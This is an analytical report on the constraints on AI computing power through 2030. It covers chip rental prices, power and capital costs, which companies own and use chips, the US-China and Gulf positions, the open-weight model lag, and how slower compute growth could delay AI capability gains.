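The demand behind these increases was real. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.5-fold growth in computing sold. AI companies also ration computing through usage limits, such as the weekly limits Anthropic introduced for Claude subscribers in August 2025. These limits are weaker evidence of a shortage than rents are, because a company that charges a flat monthly fee has reason to restrict its heaviest users even when it has spare chips.

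Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips then fell by 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". One executive said some multi-year rents had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews's summary of the report. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its asking price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

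A change in US export rules contributed to a glut of chips for rent. On 16 November the government closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. Datacentre operators in Southeast Asia then began offering their chips to other customers. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs specialist who expects the glut to be temporary.

Newer chips may also have eased the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips. Weak demand may also be a cause, since some AI companies are reselling computing they rented and don't need.

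Elon Musk said in December that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networks. He was also looking to rent GB300s for SpaceX, but only ones that were "actually online right now". If he is right, small blocks of GPUs have become easier to find while large, finished clusters remain scarce, which would make powered buildings a tighter constraint than chips. But Musk also rents out large clusters and benefits if customers think they are scarce.

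The fall in rental prices is too recent to be conclusive. The companies that publish rental indexes described prices as fairly stable in early December. Most of their data come from neoclouds rather than the hyperscalers that dominate demand. Even after the fall, a B300 GPU rented for $7.19 an hour in the US, only 7% less than in October.

### From this year to 2030

For most of 2026, smaller buyers were short of chips, while the largest companies were more often short of sites with power. Delays in the capacity Microsoft leased fit this pattern, though its suppliers had to deliver chips as well as buildings. Chips have probably become less of a constraint outside China since November.

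If sales of computing capacity keep growing 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more energy efficient each year, the power that new chips need will grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 / 1.4). The table applies that growth rate to the roughly 20 GW that the world added in 2026 and calculates the cost using Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt.

| Year | New AI capacity in the year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
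| 2026 | 20 GW | $0.9 trillion |
| 2027 | 36 GW | $1.7 trillion |
| 2028 | 64 GW | $3.0 trillion |
| 2030 | 203 GW | $9.6 trillion |

If half of the new capacity goes to the US, the country will need about 50 GW more power in 2027 and 2028 combined. The grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of datacentres in a year, so it might supply 20 GW over the two years. The on-site gas plants that Cleanview counts as under construction could supply about 14 GW more, after allowing for spare units. That leaves a gap of about 16 GW. Developers have ordered more than enough generating equipment to fill it, but much of that equipment still needs sites, permits or tenants. So power looks like the most likely constraint in the US by 2028, as long as chip production keeps up.

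Chip supply may not keep up, since TSMC's new factories are opening only gradually and memory is likely to remain scarce through 2027. Slower growth in chip supply would leave more time to expand the grid. A lack of money could also slow growth before then. Analysts expect capital spending of about $1.2 trillion in 2027, well below the $1.7 trillion in the table, although their forecasts have been too low before.

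Power and chips should be easier to expand around 2030, because the turbines and factories companies are ordering now will be running. The size of a single site needn't limit training. Ostrovsky notes that training a leading model could take 10 GW by then, more than the roughly 7 GW the largest US power plant can generate. But Epoch AI has sketched how a developer could spread such a training run across a dozen sites.

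Money is the most likely constraint by that point. Spending $9.6 trillion in one year would take almost a third of current US economic output, and investors would pay for that only if AI were already earning trillions of dollars a year. The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth, with electricity use by AI datacentres tripling between 2025 and 2030. If capacity also tripled, it would reach 90 GW by 2030, growing about 16% a year from today's 50 GW. Growth would probably be that slow only if demand fell or there were a much worse shortage than any so far.

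## Who ends up with the computing power

When chips, power or loans are scarce, the companies that can still get them add computing power faster than their competitors. A few very large companies own most of the world's AI chips, while the best-known labs mostly rent theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic together used almost a fifth of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025 and owned almost none of it. A company can have a lot of influence over computing power it neither owns nor uses if it controls a site with electricity or guarantees another company's rent.

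### Who owns the chips

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of those. Meta owned about a tenth of the world total. Epoch AI also found that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

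Nobody can count these chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many each maker sold from that maker's revenue and average prices, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has said that about half of its datacentre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half between the companies, and checks the result against their capital spending. It counts Google as the owner of all its TPU chips and Amazon as the owner of all its Trainium AI chips.

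The TPU rule was reasonable for 2025 but is going out of date, because Apollo's special purpose vehicle is now buying TPUs to lease to Anthropic. Such deals make ownership look less concentrated, but ownership in these cases is a poor guide to who decides what the chips do, since an investment fund has no use for them itself.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and serving users. The last two columns of the table show those estimates as shares of the world total.

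| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
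| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks, so 16 million seems closer. The five labs therefore probably used less than half of the total. Smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose adverts and videos probably used much of the rest.

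OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and then to 1.9 GW during 2025. Epoch AI converted those figures into a number of chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models, and got a similar answer from OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025. DeepMind's figure is much less certain. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. The range for DeepMind is wide enough that it may have had more computing power than OpenAI.

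The estimates also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run a lab's models for their own customers. Counting these chips could raise the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Both labs' shares have probably grown a lot since then. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of the year, up from 1.9 GW and about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Over the same period the world's AI capacity grew from about 30 GW to roughly 50 GW. If the forecasts are right, the two labs' combined share has risen from 11% to 20–24%.

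Anthropic's spending provides a rough check on the forecast. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, or nearly $40 billion at an annual rate. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt rents for $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so this spending would pay for about 3.3 to 4 GW. Anthropic would have to add at least another gigawatt by the end of December to reach the forecast, so the lower end is more likely.

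### If two labs keep outgrowing the world

Epoch AI illustrates how far this could go with two labs that together start with 20% of the world's computing power. If their computing power quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that sales of new computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's total computing power will eventually grow at about the same rate.

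| Growth of the two labs | Growth of the world | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 41% | 84% |
| 4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 65% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 32% | 50% |

Even the 84% is hard to believe, because growth in all other users' computing power would have to fall from 2.75-fold in the first year to only 28% in the fifth. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and have frontier labs of their own, so they are unlikely to leave nearly all the new chips to two competitors. The two competitors' growth would more likely slow towards the world's rate well before they reached 84%.

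### How shortages favour large companies

Large companies can borrow more cheaply. Suppose a hyperscaler pays 5% interest on Foxconn's $47 billion gigawatt campus and a neocloud pays 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's five-year bonds in October. If the racks last six years and everything else lasts 20, the campus costs the hyperscaler $7.6 billion a year and the neocloud $10.9 billion. Grid electricity adds about $0.7 billion to each company's annual cost. If the computing rents for $11 billion a year, the hyperscaler makes $2.7 billion and the neocloud loses $0.6 billion.

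Neoclouds can often get a lower interest rate by borrowing against a contract with a creditworthy customer, as CoreWeave has done with its Meta contract. But the computing power then goes to that customer.

A company with good credit can also profit by guaranteeing other companies' rent. Google has done this in return for share rights or a stake. If the tenant at Lake Mariner defaults, Google could end up with a powered site it didn't have to build.

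Ordering early matters most for parts that buyers can't get faster by paying more, such as TSMC's chips and large turbines. A company that orders more of them in 2027 will have to wait behind companies that ordered in 2025.

Ordering early is also a gamble, but ordering cautiously can leave a company without enough computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some competitors were taking too much risk with their spending. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that OpenAI later told investors its large lead in computing power was an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at a rate equivalent to 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic ran short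 of computing power and had to limit how much customers could use.

Sites that already have power save their owners time, which is worth more than cheap electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, modelled a 100 MW datacentre in the US over twelve years. A one-year delay cost it about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. The amounts depend on many assumptions about rents and costs, but the finding that delay costs more is consistent with how much developers are willing to pay for on-site gas.

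### Anthropic's lease on Colossus

Anthropic eased its shortage of computing power by renting from a rival. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 datacentre in Memphis, which has more than 300 MW of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It expected to have access within a month, whereas a new site would have taken a year or more.

The lease runs until May 2029 and is worth more than $40 billion in total, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk's Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*, which cites SpaceX's share prospectus. The lease also gives Anthropic capacity at Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the rent at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, and thinks the price may include a large premium. At the usual rents given by SemiAnalysis, $15 billion would pay for 1.25 to 1.5 GW. The two sites together had only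 about 1.5 GW of IT power in November, and Anthropic shares Colossus 2 with other users, so a premium seems likely.

SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had moved its own training to Colossus 2. According to Tom's Hardware (*Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*), Colossus 1's mix of GPU types makes it inefficient for training but still useful for serving customers.

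The deal is good evidence that a young lab doesn't need to own datacentres to grow quickly. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and outside lenders are paying for its TPUs. But few other labs could do the same. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year by the end of March, and the loans for its chips and buildings rely on backing from Broadcom and Google.

A company that rents computing power also risks having its landlord take it back. In remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Elon Musk said SpaceX would rent to AI companies that take the right steps to ensure their AI is good for humanity, and that it reserves the right to reclaim the computing. Anthropic has several landlords, which limits the damage any one of them could do, but losing 300 MW at short notice would still hurt while large clusters are scarce.

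### The United States and China

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to trace where chips went, and estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies own a little over 5% in Epoch AI's ownership data, but that leaves out smuggled chips and those they rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though Epoch AI's estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

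The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the total computing power available to Chinese companies. ServerNews reports that it found 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, including 2.8 million rented in other countries. The US moved to block such rentals in November, a month after the forecast came out. Without any foreign rentals, the 2027 total would be about 6 million.

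China could try to make up for having less computing power by giving most of its chips to a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written in 2025, treated this as a serious possibility because American computing is split among many companies. Pooling now looks less likely to be enough. If OpenAI's computing quadrupled again in 2026, it alone would have about 7 million H100-equivalents, more than all of China's 4.6 million.

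Individual Chinese sites are also much smaller. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the site contains, and put its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. The share is closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's late-November figure.

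A campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is larger than Horinger. The campus, which TikTok's owner ByteDance may use, has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). The Chinese lab DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in the region, TechNode (2026) reports. Each chip has about half the peak speed of an H100, so together they would add roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve users, not for training.

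China is in a much stronger position than the US on electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity in 2025, according to the investment commentator Shayne Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Much of that was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated output on average, but China still added far more power than the US.

More power doesn't help much without chips to use it, although Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does. Matching Colossus 2's computing power using Horinger's mix of chips would take about 3.1 GW of IT power and 2 million chips. China could probably find the power, but Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the number of chips at Horinger at only about 113,000.

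Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to close that gap soon. Its chairman at the time, Eric Xu, said in September that it couldn't meet demand within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's electricity supply would be a much bigger advantage in the 2030s if its chip factories had caught up by then.

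### The Gulf and Europe

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the strongest competitor to the US among the ten countries in the Carnegie model, which doesn't include China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large datacentre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation there, compared with 24 in the US, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. According to ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, however, a report by Amelia Michael for the research organisation GovAI finds that the US still has structural advantages over the UAE in building datacentres.

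The war between the US and Iran has made the Gulf riskier. Iran's military threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in the UAE, and by one estimate the cost of war insurance in the region rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In the Carnegie model, a short war leaves returns in the UAE only 1.7% below those in the US. A long war that delays construction by a year leaves them 7.8% below US returns and moves the UAE down to sixth place.

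Europe is much further behind. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing, and Europe's large publicly reported AI datacentres together seem to have less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, but a year later nobody had started building one. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Europe was planning seven for about €30 billion. At Foxconn's price, that would buy less than 1 GW in total.

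### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models, most of which come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips, appear to be months rather than years behind the best closed models. This suggests that computing power alone doesn't determine how good a model is. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on its own index.

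The lag is longer for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train for the published questions. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Those figures are older than Raschka's, so the lag on private tests may also have shrunk. All these comparisons exclude any stronger models that closed labs have not released.

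Even a lag of eight to ten months is short for such a large difference in computing power. Shayne Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should put American models about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates the actual lead at about 6.5 months and attributes the smaller lead to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's government rejects American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively and maliciously.

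Labs also learn from each other without copying outputs. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training computation. Epoch doubts that imitation is enough for smaller labs to close the gap, and so far it hasn't been. A lab that depends on imitation also has to wait for someone else to make the advance.

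Concentrated computing power has therefore given the leading labs models that are months ahead in quality, and a much larger advantage in how much they can do with them. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a small company needs as many chips as a hyperscaler to run a million copies of it. A lab with ten times the computing power can serve roughly ten times as many users with a similar model, or run ten times as many AI agents on its own research.

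## How the constraints affect the pace of AI progress

A lab divides its computing between training new models, running experiments and serving users. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each of these took about a third of AI's electricity. Experiments show researchers which ideas will improve the next model, and users bring in money for more chips. A shortage of power, chips or loans slows AI progress by leaving less computing for training, experiments and users.

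The split of computing between serving customers and developing models varies by lab. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A lab that runs short of computing can either serve fewer customers, which costs it revenue immediately, or do less research, which delays its next model. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* argues that labs would much rather serve fewer customers than cut research, because they expect today's models to look poor within a year.

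### How fast computing can grow

The amount of computing that companies buy each year depends on how much they spend and how much each dollar buys:

growth in new computing = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. At those rates, purchases of new computing would grow 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). In 2025 they grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. If spending grew by 70% that year, each dollar must have bought 59% more computing than in 2024.

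Several things probably account for the difference. The 30% is a long-run average, but the gains come in jumps when buyers switch to a new generation of chips, as they did in 2025. Nvidia's B200 has 2.3 times the peak speed of the H100. The 70% covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips, so spending on chips alone may have grown faster. The 70% also leaves out neoclouds and SpaceXAI, which were buying chips too.

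The equation fits 2026 better. Capital spending by the four largest spenders was up 84% in the third quarter. With the usual 30% gain, that implies 2.4-fold growth, close to the measured average of about 2.5-fold since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies first rushed to buy H100s. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

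Power can limit the growth of computing more tightly than money does. If the amount of new power from the grid and on-site plants grew only 1.5-fold each year, and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, the amount of new computing would grow 2.1-fold a year, however much money companies had.

### What fourfold growth would cost

OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year by taking a larger share of the world's total, but that growth may be slowing a little. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, compared with threefold a year before. With chips that are 40% more efficient each year, its computing capacity would still grow 3.5-fold a year.

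Once the leading labs can't take a larger share of the world's computing, their own computing can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI argues that fourfold annual growth would then require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year. By the equation above, spending would have to multiply by 3.1 each year if a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, or by 2.5 if the unusually large gain of 2025 continued. The table starts from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in capital spending in 2027.

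| Year | Spending if each dollar buys 59% more each year | Spending if each dollar buys 30% more each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $6.3 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $16 trillion | $29 trillion |

The 2030 figures are between an eighth and a quarter of the world's current economic output. Companies could spend that much only if AI had already made the economy grow far faster than it does now. If spending instead keeps growing by 70%, the labs' computing will grow 2.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

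That would be a slowdown, but Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop. Chips stay in use for years, so even flat spending adds to the total. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so companies added twice as much during the year as they had at the start. If they had then kept spending the same amount on chips that improved by 30% a year, the stock would have grown by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, ignoring any chips that wore out.

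### Longer construction times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that computing power would grow more slowly as projects got larger, even if investors stayed keen. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next one. Each step also takes longer than the last, because a larger project depends on things that take longer to build.

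| Lab's investment in computing | What the project needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased GPUs | About six months |
| $3 billion | A new datacentre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large datacentre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

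Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in spending on a computing cluster adds about a year to its construction time, though they also mention eight months. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and they estimate that this amount is growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer construction times moves the date to about 2035.

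Long waits also make it harder to know how much computing to order. Suppose a lab's revenue could grow either fivefold or tenfold a year. The higher forecast is twice the lower one after one year and four times the lower one after two. In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a similar reason for holding back. He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing for the end of 2027 and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*.

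The predicted slowdown has not arrived yet. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year. Both rates are well above 2.2-fold. Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. The hyperscalers' long leases and the chip suppliers' guarantees let a lab order more computing capacity before it knows how much its last expansion will earn.

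Edelman and Ho were right that waiting times would lengthen, as the queue for large turbines shows. They also point out that developers could shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have the money, and that better measures of what AI is worth could let investors decide sooner.

### Power for the largest training run

One training run has usually taken place at a single site, so the largest sites could limit the largest models. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the American electricity industry's research institute and Epoch AI, estimated that the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025. It forecast future runs with this formula:

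growth in power = growth in training computing / (growth in length of run × growth in energy efficiency)

If each year the computing used for training grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, the power needed for the largest run grows 2.3-fold a year. This is close to the measured trend since 2018, which is 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would need more than 4 GW by 2030.

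EPRI's main forecast is higher, at 2.6-fold a year, because training runs can't keep getting longer. Many already last about 100 days. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would be pointless, since a rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. Competition favours even shorter runs. If developers use larger clusters instead of longer runs, the largest run could need up to 16 GW by 2030. They might instead accept slower growth in training compute, and EPRI treats this possibility as the forecast's main uncertainty.

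Labs no longer publish enough to check this directly. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. But the record for power at one site has been growing 2.3-fold a year, about as fast as the largest run's power needs are expected to grow. Colossus 2 could already supply a run of the size EPRI expected by 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus should have about 3 GW of site power in 2028. That would be enough for the largest run until 2029 if power needs grow 2.2-fold a year, or until the second half of 2028 if they grow 2.6-fold.

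After that, developers would need larger sites than any now due by 2028, or several sites working together. In multi-site training, each datacentre processes part of the data, and the sites exchange updates often enough to keep one shared model. Google has trained its Gemini models across datacentres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. In principle, signals travel fast enough to link sites thousands of miles apart, but longer distances make training less efficient and the links require a lot of fibre-optic cable.

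Multi-site training could remove the limit that a single site's grid connection or air permit puts on a model. In Epoch AI's example, a 10 GW training run is split among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 MW, about as much as Stargate Abilene already has. The run would still need as much power and as many chips in total, and 10 GW would cost about $470 billion at Foxconn's price. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they train across long distances.

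Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training compute could grow fourfold a year through 2030, with the largest run needing more than 5 GW. That estimate was slightly cautious, as training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The power looks attainable with two or three sites. At Foxconn's price, 5 GW of datacentre capacity would cost $235 billion, slightly more than Amazon plans to spend in 2026.

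But a lab needs computing for more than one training run. If training still took a third of its power, a lab with a 5 GW run would need about 15 GW in total, costing about $700 billion. The largest run could therefore stop growing fourfold a year well before power ran out, because the lab couldn't pay for the rest of its computing.

### From less computing to later capabilities

The more closely AI ability follows computing, the more a slowdown in computing would delay AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate this delay. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the AI testing group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

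Their model has two parts. First, time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, meaning the methods that turn computing into ability. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing, and new ideas may get harder to find over time. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental computing. If a lab keeps the same split between training and experiments, the result is:

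growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computing

Here γ is the effect of training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and λ/β is the effect on algorithms of compute used for experiments. Growth rates are measured on a log scale, so twofold growth is half as fast as fourfold growth over the same period. Because time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the multiplier was constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven.

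They tested the first part on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of computing, so comparing them isolates γ. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. They estimated γ at 0.45, which means ten times the training computing makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

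Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI would reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years instead of four. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth in computing slows.

These dates are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. OpenAI has changed its spending plans at least twice since it made the projections in September 2025. Two model families are little evidence, and the line flattened for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a time horizon of one week would arrive seven years late instead of two. Steady growth in both computing and ability also doesn't prove that one causes the other, because staff and investment grew at the same time.

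Because of the same logarithmic relationship, small losses of computing set a lab back only slightly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in ability takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last one, so a lab that gives up a large share of its computing loses less ground than people might expect. Losing half its computing sets a lab back six months if its computing is growing fourfold a year, or nine months if it is growing 2.5-fold.

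### Better algorithms and cheaper AI

Better algorithms could make up for some of the shortfall in computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so a given amount of computing power can do what would have taken about 3.5 times as much a year earlier. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold.

Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, which contributes almost as much to progress as fourfold growth in computing. The effect of slower computing growth therefore depends heavily on whether algorithms would keep improving that fast with less computing. The table is based on an initial doubling time of seven months and a fall in a lab's computing growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year.

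| Scenario | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|
| Computing keeps growing fourfold | 7 months |
| Computing slows, but algorithms don't | 8.5 months |
| Computing slows, and algorithms slow in proportion | 10.6 months |

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the metric, METR expected limits on computing to slow progress somewhat, but thought labs would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

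Cheaper inference, which means running a finished model, can also free up computing. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Suppose a lab uses a quarter of its computing to serve users and then halves the amount it needs for that. It would have 17% more computing for research, about what it would gain in six weeks if its computing grew fourfold a year. Such savings may not last, because customers tend to use more when prices fall. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it has.

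Higher revenue from the same chips helps a lab pay for more of them. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. But if chips or power are scarce, some of the extra money only bids up prices, so a lab's spending grows faster than its computing. In July, Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. That is about $11 an hour for each GPU, roughly twice the usual price according to Dwarkesh Podcast.

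### AI that does AI research

AI could offset more of a slowdown if it took over much of the research. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month. In its paper, METR said substantial automation of AI research was likely once models could do tasks that take a person tens of hours, and it expected progress to speed up then.

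Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules this out by assuming that experimental computing is the only input to better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast would fail if AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips.

An extended version of the model includes human researchers. It uses an estimate for OpenAI in which researchers' labour makes up about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress and computing makes up one-third. Halving the growth of computing then slows the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small mainly because OpenAI's staff grows by only about 60% a year, but the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster. If AI multiplied research labour by ten while computing for experiments stayed the same, the total research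 input would rise 4.7-fold (10^0.67). In the main model, which leaves out researchers, it wouldn't rise at all.

The case for the stricter view is that a new idea is worth little until someone has tested it. If AI researchers produced ten times as many ideas, they would have to test them on the same chips, and they would need chips to run on too. Labs already use a great deal of computing to test ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on Epoch AI's research, that OpenAI uses about a tenth of its research computing for training and the rest for experiments. But AI researchers might waste fewer experiments, learn more from small ones, and find ways to reduce the computing that every later experiment needs.

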